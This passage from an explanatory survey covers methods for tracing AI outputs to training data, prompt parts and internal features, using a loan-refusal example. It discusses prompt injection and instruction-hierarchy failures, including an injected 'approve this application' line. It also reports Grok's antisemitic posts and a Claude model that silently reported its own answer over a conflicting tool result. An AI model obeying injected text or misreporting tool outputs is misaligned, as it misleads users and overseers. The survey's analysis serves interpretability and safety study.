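Finding where the wording of an answer appears in the training data is much easier. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for Ai2's open OLMo models, searching all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data in about four and a half seconds per answer. It is fast because its index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so finding a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. The tool finds the longest word-for-word matches, keeps those that are long and contain uncommon words, and shows up to ten documents for each. If a model says that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, a user can open the web page that contains the same words and judge whether it is reliable.

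Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat the documents as the cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. A letter refusing a loan might contain a stock phrase that appears on thousands of pages, none of which affected the decision. The documents that did affect it may share no wording with the letter, as with the science-fiction scene that influenced the reply about shutdown. Small changes can also hide a direct source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a piece of code breaks long matches into short ones that many files share. OLMoTrace then ranked the true source far lower than a competing method did on passages of more than about 15 tokens.

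Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, tested methods for identifying the document that supports a model's answer, which takes more than matching words. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist and trained nine language models on them, so they knew where each fact came from. They made the task harder by adding decoy articles, which kept the subject and style of an original but lacked the facts needed for the answer, and by disguising some questions with, for example, role-play or irrelevant text. The best of eleven standard search methods put a correct source in its top ten for 37% of answers on average. A ranking model they trained for the task did so for 52%. A correct match shows that a document contains the fact, but not that it caused the answer, since the model might have given the same answer without it.

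### How far the methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined whether different methods pick out the same documents. They applied twelve methods to seven language models, each fine-tuned on five data sets. The methods belonged to four families, which compare gradients, the model's own activations, a separate model's summaries of the text, or the words themselves.

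Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient methods and methods using a separate model was negligible. Methods within the same family agreed moderately at best. Simple gradient comparison and the influence function both use gradients, but their rankings of the full data were almost unrelated.

Agreement looked better when Schoenegger and Roth asked the narrower question of whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for pairs of methods from the same family, and the only pairs from different families to exceed 65% combined word matching with a separate model's summaries. These figures are somewhat generous because the test learns the direction of the relationship separately for each output, so a method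 that ranked documents in exactly the opposite order to another would count as a perfect predictor of it.

The study shows that the choice of method can determine the answer, but it did not test which method is right. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. If a lender and a refused applicant each hired an expert, the two experts could honestly name different documents.

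### Obstacles that a better method would not remove

Some of the difficulty comes from training itself. The starting weights and the order of the data are usually random, so two training runs on the same data produce different models, and one might approve a borderline applicant whom the other refuses. Ilyas and Engstrom express this by splitting the expected error of an attribution method into two parts:

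E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f̂ is the predicted output, f is the output after retraining, and E is the average over many training runs. A better method can reduce the first part. The second part is variation between runs, which no method can attribute to the data because the data did not cause it. MAGIC avoids this variation by holding every random choice fixed, so it analyzes the particular model that refused the applicant. The developer must then be able to reproduce the original run exactly. The training procedure must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures don't. One remedy is to start the analysis from the model as it stood after a few hundred training steps, but this leaves out the effect of any data used earlier.

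Influence may also be spread too thinly to trace to particular documents. Grosse and colleagues found that some sequences had much more influence than others, but the total was spread over many of them, which suggests that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a handful. In the applicant's case, a great many pages could each have made a refusal very slightly more likely. It may then be more useful to ask about the effect of a whole category of pages, which a developer can test by training the model with and without that category.

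Another model may have written the influential examples. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), points out that this adds a second layer of unknown sources, because that model's weights contain no links to its own training data either. Reading such examples may not reveal what they teach, as was shown when sequences of numbers passed a liking for owls from one model to another.

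Researchers can sometimes identify which model wrote the answers that another model was trained on. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaces the words in models' answers with parts of speech, such as noun or verb, and counts recurring sequences. It then compares these patterns with those of several candidate models, allowing for how much the candidates resemble one another. The method was tested on twelve public models descended from two that had learned from the answers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. It correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the source for all twelve, even though other developers had since trained them further. The method can fail to separate closely related candidates, and a candidate may have supplied data even if the method finds no match. It also doesn't identify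 any particular document.

That method needs only the models' answers, but tracing an output to training documents requires access to those documents, which developers of leading models generally keep secret.

### Models built to reveal their sources

Instead of reconstructing influence afterwards, a developer can build a model so that its answers come with a link to the training data. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, did this by changing the last stage of the calculation. In an ordinary model, the final layer produces a list of numbers, *z*, and a matrix W turns it into a score for every possible next token. Their design, PRISM, splits *z* into a few learned patterns called prototypes, *p*, each with a strength *a* of zero or more, plus a remainder *r*:

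z = a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + aₖpₖ + r

The token scores split in the same way, because Wz = a₁Wp₁ + … + aₖWpₖ + Wr, so a user can see how much each prototype added to the score of a given word. During training, an extra loss term pulls every prototype towards the activations that training text produces, which lets the user look up the passages whose activations are closest to it. For example, when a small PRISM model completes a story about a boy who learns that broken things can be fixed with a little "glue", "love" or "patience", the user can inspect the prototypes that contributed to each word's score.

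Ley and colleagues trained models with up to 1.6 billion weights. Their average scores on standard tests equalled those of ordinary models of the same size or were at most 2.5 percentage points lower. Attribution was about 500 times as fast as gradient-based methods that used the same amount of memory. Suppressing a prototype could also remove an unwanted behaviour without retraining, which is direct evidence that the prototype contributed to that behaviour.

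The remainder *r* is an acknowledged gap: when it is large, the model is relying on information that the prototypes do not capture. Ley and colleagues treat each prototype as the centre of a cluster of training passages, so it does not correspond to a single document. PRISM can show that a prototype raised the score of "refuse" but not why the application file activated it, because the layers before the final stage are the same as in an ordinary model. The structure was clearest when the researchers trained a model with prototypes from the start, so the approach offers less for existing models.

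In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the data set behind an answer. They gave each data set its own tag and trained the models on every example both in its normal form and with a special marker before the question and the tag after the answer. A developer who adds the marker to a question gets an answer followed by a tag, while ordinary users see no difference. The developer can also name a data set in the prompt to make the model refuse questions related to it.

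In tests with five data sets and two models of about 8 billion weights, DebugLM's tags were correct for about 96% of new questions, compared with about 98% for a separate small classifier trained to guess the data set from the answer. DebugLM had an advantage when Mo and colleagues restricted answers to a single letter, because methods that compare the text of answers then had almost no text to compare. It also worked with 199 separate tags for individual authors in one data set. When answers drew on two sources, it found both more than 99% of the time, but a result counted as correct if both tags appeared somewhere in ten attempts.

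These tests show that the model can recognise which data set a question belongs to. Mo and colleagues did not check whether removing a data set and retraining the model changed its answers, so the tests do not establish that the data set caused the answer. The tags also covered only the later stages of training. If a lender's model refused an applicant because of something in its pretraining data, a tag for any of the five data sets would be wrong.

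Mo and colleagues acknowledge that developers cannot add the tags to a finished model, and that nobody knows whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone deliberately trains a model to give false tags, making invented information seem more credible.

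## Tracing an output to the prompt and other inputs

Training-data attribution depends on documents that developers rarely release, but the lender already has the application file. An analyst can change a sentence, rerun the model and compare the results within minutes, which makes the input the easiest part of a decision to test. The analyst still has to decide what to change and how to turn the results into scores, and two sound methods can produce different scores for the same refusal.

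### Deleting a part and running the model again

The simplest method is the one the analyst used earlier on the sentence about eight months without work. If f(x) is the probability of a refusal given the whole file x, then

score of part i = f(x) − f(x without i)

A file with 20 sentences needs 21 runs, or more if the analyst repeats each run because the model can give different answers to the same input.

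To test what a model would do without a sentence in a letter, an analyst can delete the sentence. But a scoring model that expects a figure for income needs some figure in its place, which researchers call the baseline. A baseline of zero would describe a person with no income, whose prospects are worse, while the average income of past applicants would give a different comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) also points out that the altered input may look like nothing in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

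### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient gives the slope of the output with respect to each number in the input, so it shows how a very small change to that number would affect the output. One backward pass through the network produces all the slopes at once, so the method takes little compute. For a language model, the analyst takes the slopes with respect to the numbers that represent each word.

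Slopes can miss an input that plainly mattered. Suppose a model's refusal score rises from 0 to 1 as missed payments go from none to one, and stays at 1 after that. For an applicant with two missed payments the slope is 0, because slightly more or fewer would make no difference, yet the missed payments are the whole reason for the refusal. Sundararajan and colleagues used a function of this shape to argue for their alternative, integrated gradients. It moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the slopes on the way:

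IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of no missed payments, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. The scores for all the inputs add up to the difference between the outputs at x and x′, a property called completeness. The calculation typically takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

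### Shapley values and a refusal with two sufficient causes

Suppose the lender's model refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income and anyone with a long employment gap. This applicant has both. Deleting either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so each scores 0, even though the model would approve the applicant if both were deleted.

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how players in a game should divide a shared payoff, handles this case differently. Imagine adding the parts of the file one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output changes when part i arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

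φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parts, and the sum covers every set S of parts that leaves out i. |S| is the number of parts in S, and v(S) is the output when only those parts are present. The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. With two facts, the set S that precedes A is either empty or contains only B, and each case has a weight of ½. If A comes first, it turns an approval into a refusal. If B comes first, A adds nothing. So

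φ_A = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

and B also gets ½.

Researchers have used this arithmetic to criticise both methods. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) criticises deletion for giving 0 to two parts that are both important. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) applies the same sums to two identical AI models and criticises the Shapley value for giving credit to a model that could be removed without loss. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. Deleting A shows that this applicant would still have been refused without A if everything else had stayed the same. The Shapley value measures how much A adds on average when the other facts may or may not be present. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the average amount by which a fact brings a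 random set of other facts closer to being sufficient for the outcome. Here, A is sufficient for the refusal but not necessary.

Philosophers and lawyers know the problem from the "but for" test, under which A caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without A. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election won by 11 votes to 0, where no single vote changed the result, so none counts as a cause under the test. They propose a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make a factor decisive. In the loan case, one change (removing B) makes A decisive, so A's degree of responsibility is ½, the same as its Shapley value. The two measures can differ, however. Each voter in the election has a degree of responsibility of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that vote became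 decisive, but a Shapley value of 1/11, because the Shapley value divides the result equally among the 11 voters.

Comparing three possible models shows that the Shapley value also omits something the applicant needs to know. The scores are for an applicant with both A and B.

| The model refuses if the file has | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
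| A or B | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| both A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| A, whatever B is | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An applicant who paid off the debts would get the loan from the model in the second row but not from the one in the first, even though the two models have identical Shapley values. Their deletion scores differ, because deleting the debts alone reverses the refusal only in the second row. Deleting both facts is also worth trying, because without that test the two zeros in the first row could come from a model that ignores A and B.

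*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) shows the practical consequences for the checklists that judge models use to grade answers. In its worked example, one check has a Shapley credit of 0.83 for catching flawed answers, yet deleting it changes no verdict because other checks fail the same answers. Deleting a second check instead would also be safe. But if both were deleted, one flawed answer would be caught only by a check that also fails a correct answer. The attribution therefore has to be recalculated after every edit.

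### The choice of what counts as absent

The best-known software for Shapley values follows SHAP, a method Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. An exact calculation for 30 facts would involve more than a billion subsets, so in practice the software estimates the values from a sample of them. Part of SHAP's appeal is a theorem that only one way of dividing the output satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

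*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that this uniqueness means little, because the theorem applies only after someone has decided what the output is when a fact is absent. That person could, for example, replace the fact with a baseline value or average the output over past cases that match the applicant on the remaining facts.

The second option, averaging, can give credit to an input the model never uses. In one of their examples, the output is y², and the model ignores x. The case to explain has x = 5 and y = 5, while nearly all other cases have x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2. Its output of 25 is 22.5 above the average of 2.5, and the method divides that difference between x and y. Because y is always 5 when x is 5, knowing x is enough to predict the output, so x receives half the credit, or 11.25. With a baseline value, x would receive nothing.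 When they applied averaging to a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, it gave non-zero scores to seven features the model did not use. An auditor who relied on this method could accuse a lender of using an applicant's ethnicity when the model had only used inputs that correlate with it.

Methods can also disagree when they share a baseline. Suppose a lender caps a loan at the smaller of two limits, one based on income and the other on collateral. For one applicant, the income limit is 1 and the collateral limit is 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients attributes the whole loan to income, because the income limit is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value attributes ½ to each, because raising either limit has no effect while the other is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who devised the mathematical version of this example, concede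 that preferring one result over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may find it more useful to know what to change than to see a score. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". Software finds one by searching altered versions of the application for the one closest to the original that would be approved. The search needs only the model's outputs, not its weights. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) discusses using these explanations to understand a decision, contest it and alter future ones.

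In the A-or-B case, the smallest change that alters the decision removes both facts. This tells the applicant that clearing the debts alone will not be enough, which they could not learn from scores of zero for both facts or one half for each.

The "closest" change may differ between applicants, an objection the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raises in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Reducing debts by $1,000 may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another, who could more easily add a second earner to the application. Several quite different changes may each be enough to change the decision, so a lender that reports only one has chosen which part of the model's behaviour the applicant sees.

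### An impossibility theorem

People often infer more from attribution scores than the scores can support. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for many methods, a positive score does not guarantee that increasing the input would increase the output. For example, if income has a positive score for approval, more income might not help.

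Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, or the average baseline output if there are several baselines. Linearity means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions. The theorem does not apply to deletion, which is not complete because its scores for A and B add up to 0 when the output has changed by 1.

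The theorem also requires a rich enough class of models. For any way the output could behave in a small range around the applicant's own value, the class must contain models that match that behavior exactly within the range and are simple and piecewise linear outside it. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition, but linear models do not. The feature must vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. The baseline must give some weight to values outside the small range.

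Now suppose someone wants to know whether approval becomes more or less likely as income rises slightly, with everything else fixed, and sees only the attribution. Let specificity be the chance of correctly accepting "more likely" and sensitivity the chance of correctly detecting "less likely", each for the worst-case model that fits the description. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

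Tossing a coin without looking at the model achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. So "no better than random guessing" describes what a user can guarantee across all the models in the class. It does not mean that every SHAP score for every real model is noise.

A model with one feature shows why the theorem holds. If the probability of approval is 0.6 at the applicant's income and 0.4 at the baseline income, any complete method must give income a score of +0.2, whether the probability is rising or falling at the applicant's income. The proof generalises this by showing that, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both.

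Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard data sets, including one of credit approvals, because the methods might work better on real networks than in the worst case. They tested whether the scores showed which way a feature should change and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

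Several narrower questions can still be answered. A gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to a small enough change, and for linear models most methods recover the true behaviour. For larger changes, an analyst can run the model on many altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model with ten features whose output never changes faster than its input. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, without false alarms, over 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. If an applicant asks about one specific change, such as $1,000 less debt, a handful of runs is enough.

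### Attribution in long prompts

A sentence in a prompt is either present or absent, so it lacks the range of values the theorem assumes, but the table of A-or-B models shows that a similar ambiguity still arises. Language models also pose a practical problem because they output a passage of text rather than a single score. Analysts usually get a score by keeping the original response fixed and measuring how much less probable it becomes when they remove part of the prompt.

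ContextCite, a method from 2024, does this with random deletions. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies it by creating 64 versions of the prompt, keeping each source in each version with a probability of one half. It then fits a simple equation that predicts the response's probability from which sources are present, with a penalty that pushes small weights towards zero. Each source's weight is its score. If the equation instead predicted the A-or-B refusal as 0 or 1, A would get a weight of about ½ before the penalty, because versions with A always lead to a refusal and versions without it do so half the time. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to estimate all the single-deletion scores at once.

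Analysts can also use random deletions to test the scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common checks. In one, the analyst removes the sources with the highest scores and measures how far the response's probability falls. The other tests how well the scores predict the relative effects of different sets of deletions, much as researchers test training-data attribution by retraining. Neither check depends on whether the scores look reasonable to a person, but both test only what the scores predict about deletions. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) acknowledges that when outsiders cannot observe the model's internal steps, there is no definitive answer to compare an attribution with.

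AI agents add steps between the input and the final output. A lending agent might fetch a credit report, summarise it and refuse the application based on the summary. Scoring each message only by its influence on the refusal may identify the summary but miss the report. Tokengeist works backwards, first finding which messages influenced the refusal and then what influenced those messages. With ContextCite as the scoring method, working backwards improved every accuracy measure for all four models tested.

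### Conflicting instructions

The parts of a prompt do not have equal authority. The lender may use the system prompt to instruct the model to refuse anyone with debts above 40% of income, the applicant may ask it to make an exception, and a reference letter retrieved by the system may contain "approve this application". The model's developer may also have trained it to put the developer's rules above all of these.

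In 2024, researchers at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by where they come from. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system prompt, user, conversation history and tool output, such as a retrieved document. It adds that a message is not inherently an instruction. An email that is plain information in one conversation can be an implied request to share confidential project details in another. A prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly obeys text of this kind. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding a system instruction to be safe.

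Deletion can mislead in these cases. If the model ignores the lender's 40% rule, removing the rule changes nothing, so the rule scores 0. The score is correct, but the rule should have affected the output. To find out why it didn't, the analyst has to change how the instruction reaches the model.

A system prompt normally comes first, arrives in a message marked as "system" and reads like a policy, and any of these features could explain why it succeeds or fails. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) varies them separately in 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting lines shared one message, their order largely decided which one won. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, a policy placed first in the system message won less often than the same text placed first in a labelled user message. This happened in all 26 combinations of model and mode, by margins of 6% to 49%, and is the opposite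 of what the hierarchy requires.

Other models may behave differently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested conflicts between system and user instructions in eight models and found that some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and some were unaffected by which channel carried the instruction. In the Gemma-4 family, the system prompt's advantage grew with model size. These conflicts concerned formatting, vocabulary and style, which software can check, so the results may not carry over to instructions about safety or lending. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests a case closer to the reference letter. It places an unauthorised instruction inside a tool's output, then varies how that instruction is presented and how strongly the system prompt warns against it. The rest of the conversation stays the same, so a change in behaviour points to the part the researchers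 varied.

### The Grok posts of July 2025

The best-known public case of tracing bad behaviour to a prompt concerns Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software around the model had unintentionally added outdated instructions to the prompt at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, and that they stayed live for 16 hours.

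To find the wording responsible, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments" (an ablation is a test in which one removes something and observes the effect). It identified three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second was an instruction to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in the reply, and the third was an instruction to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to prioritize engaging replies over its core values and to reinforce hateful views that users had already expressed in the same thread.

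Several circumstances made this trace possible. The behaviour began soon after a change with a recorded time, and xAI said the change did not involve the underlying model. The possible causes were a limited number of readable sentences, which staff could remove while keeping the weights fixed. The posts were extreme enough to recognise without a subtle measure, and xAI had the complete prompt and could run it again.

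xAI did not say how often the offensive posts appeared with and without each line, or whether it removed the lines one at a time or together. If two of the lines were each enough to cause the behaviour, removing them one at a time would not have stopped it, and both would have looked harmless. Another possible cause is a public instruction not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI added over the July 4 weekend, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). WSJ's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* reports that xAI removed this instruction on the night of July 8, a few hours after the posts had stopped. Timing alone therefore cannot rule the instruction out, but it is not among the three lines xAI blamed.

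The prompt lines also do not explain where the content came from, since none of them mentions Jews or Hitler. Some of it came from the posts Grok was replying to, but Engadget notes that Grok sometimes made Nazi references without prompting. Musk later wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's political behaviour through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). Training may have made the model capable of this behaviour, and the prompt lines may have triggered it on July 8.

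Two other Grok incidents show how much depends on the wording of the prompt. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. According to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI traced this to an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, an instruction that was easy to connect with the behaviour. When Grok 4 began looking up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions, xAI's explanation was that the model had inferred from a question about what it "thought" that it should align with xAI or Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Because there was no specific instruction to remove, xAI changed the system prompt to counteract the behaviour.

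Smaller effects are much harder to trace. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of testing had found no harm. After users complained about quality, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the instruction had lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that two unrelated changes had also affected different users at different times, so the problem looked like a general decline with no clear starting point.

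### Models simple enough to read

Rudin argues that developers should avoid opaque models for high-stakes decisions rather than try to explain them. A post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the person affected cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model reaches them. For example, if race correlates with age and criminal history, an explanation based on race can predict the outputs of a model that uses only age and criminal history.

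The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee write that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. Rudin calls the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, at least for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. One piece of evidence is a model with three rules that, on data from Broward County, Florida, has similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions to COMPAS. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to assess the risk of reoffending, and it takes more than 130 factors into account. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences.

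COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because experts designed it by hand and it is opaque because of trade secrecy. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO provided a better test for lending. It asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed just as well on the data, and a team that submitted one won a prize. This is only one data set, but Rudin also argues more generally that finite data usually permit many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and that a large set of such models probably includes a simple one. Rudin presents this as a theory that might explain the results, not as a proof.

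Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under either rule, the lender would have to show that it needs a language model.

The main reply is that no such alternative exists for open-ended language tasks. Nobody has written a short list of rules that can summarise any letter, answer any question or hold a conversation. Rudin's evidence does not cover these tasks, and the proposal would permit a black box where no transparent model exists. Rudin also points to image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with learned examples and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. The prototype language models of Ley and colleagues apply a similar idea to text, but only the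 last stage of their calculation can be inspected.

Deciding whether to grant a loan is not an open-ended language task, though, so a lender could use a language model to extract income, debts and employment dates from the documents, then pass them to a scoring rule that anyone can read. The extraction would remain opaque, but the applicant could check its results. If the model recorded eight months of parental leave as unemployment, the applicant could see and correct the error without anyone having to work out why the model made it.

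## Tracing the computation inside the model

If a model keeps recording parental leave as unemployment, someone has to examine what it computes between reading a file and writing the record, not just correct each file. Mechanistic interpretability researchers do this by looking for recognisable parts of the computation and changing them to see whether the output changes.

### Why single neurons seemed unreadable

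Neurons are the obvious parts to examine. A transformer, the design behind current language models, alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. "Neuron" usually means a unit inside an MLP layer, whose activation is a single number. If one neuron were active exactly when a file mentioned a career break, tracing its part in a refusal would be fairly easy.

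Many neurons were polysemantic, meaning they responded to more than one concept. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers' leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

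Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose they have to represent three concepts, and the network gives each one a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

employment gap = (1, 0)
sonnet = (−½, √3/2)
motorcycle repair = (−½, −√3/2)

A later layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying the two activations by the concept's coordinates and adding the results. If the text mentions only an employment gap, the activations are (1, 0) and the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If an employment gap and a sonnet appear together, the activations add up to (½, √3/2) and each of those two concepts measures only ½, so the scheme works best when concepts rarely appear together. An engineer watching only the first neuron would learn very little, because it reacts to all three subjects.

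A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons, with little interference between the directions. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding" and tried to recover the directions instead.

### Splitting activations into features

The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few items from a long list. The items are called features. The autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature:

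f = g(W_enc(x − b) + c)

Here x is the activation, the autoencoder learns W_enc, b and c in training, and g typically sets negative values to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f + b. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second keeps the number of active features small, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three directions and turn (1, 0) into "employment gap: 1".

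Researchers, or another model, label a feature after reading the passages on which it is most active, because the autoencoder's training doesn't specify what the features should mean. Some concepts never get a feature, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes these gaps as unpredictable.

### Building an attribution graph

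A list of the features active during a refusal does not show which of them contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this problem with attribution graphs, which diagram features and their estimated effects on one another and on one output.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It is trained to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers, and each of its features can contribute to every later layer. Substituting the transcoder for the MLP layers gives a replacement model, which computes with features instead of neurons. On an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of prompts. The sample excluded tokens that the original had predicted wrongly or with high confidence.

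To study a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement in two ways. At each point, they add an error term equal to the difference between the original model's output and the transcoder's. They also reuse the original run's attention patterns, which determine how much information each position takes from the others. The corrected model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

The nodes of the graph are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the possible outputs. With the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is a simple product:

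effect of s on t = a_s × w_s→t

where a_s is the activation of s and w_s→t is the weight connecting the two. The effects arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature for unstable income receives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from an "employment gap" feature, 0.5 from a "short contracts" feature and −0.3 from an error term. Its total input is 1.4, and most of that comes from the employment gap.

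Even a short prompt can produce millions of these edges. Software removes the parts with little influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then sort the remaining nodes by hand into groups with similar meanings.

Since the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) tested such hypotheses on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from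 a prompt about Oakland, it answered Sacramento. Swapping features is the more convincing test because damaging almost any part of a model might spoil an answer, whereas the swap produced the particular answer the graph predicted.

### An answer computed before the tool ran

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed in automated tests that the model sometimes ignored tool results that were wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one example, in which a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem using a tool that runs code. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately.

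The transcript is compatible with several explanations. The model might have miscopied the tool's output, redone the sum after seeing 492, or already had an answer before it called the tool. Output from a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text, suggested the last explanation. The researchers checked this explanation with an attribution graph made of sparse-autoencoder features.

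In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem, before any tool call. When the model wrote its final answer, attention brought in an "ends in 91" feature from the question, which favoured 491, and an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's output, which favoured 492. The model attended more strongly to the earlier answer, which outweighed the tool's result.

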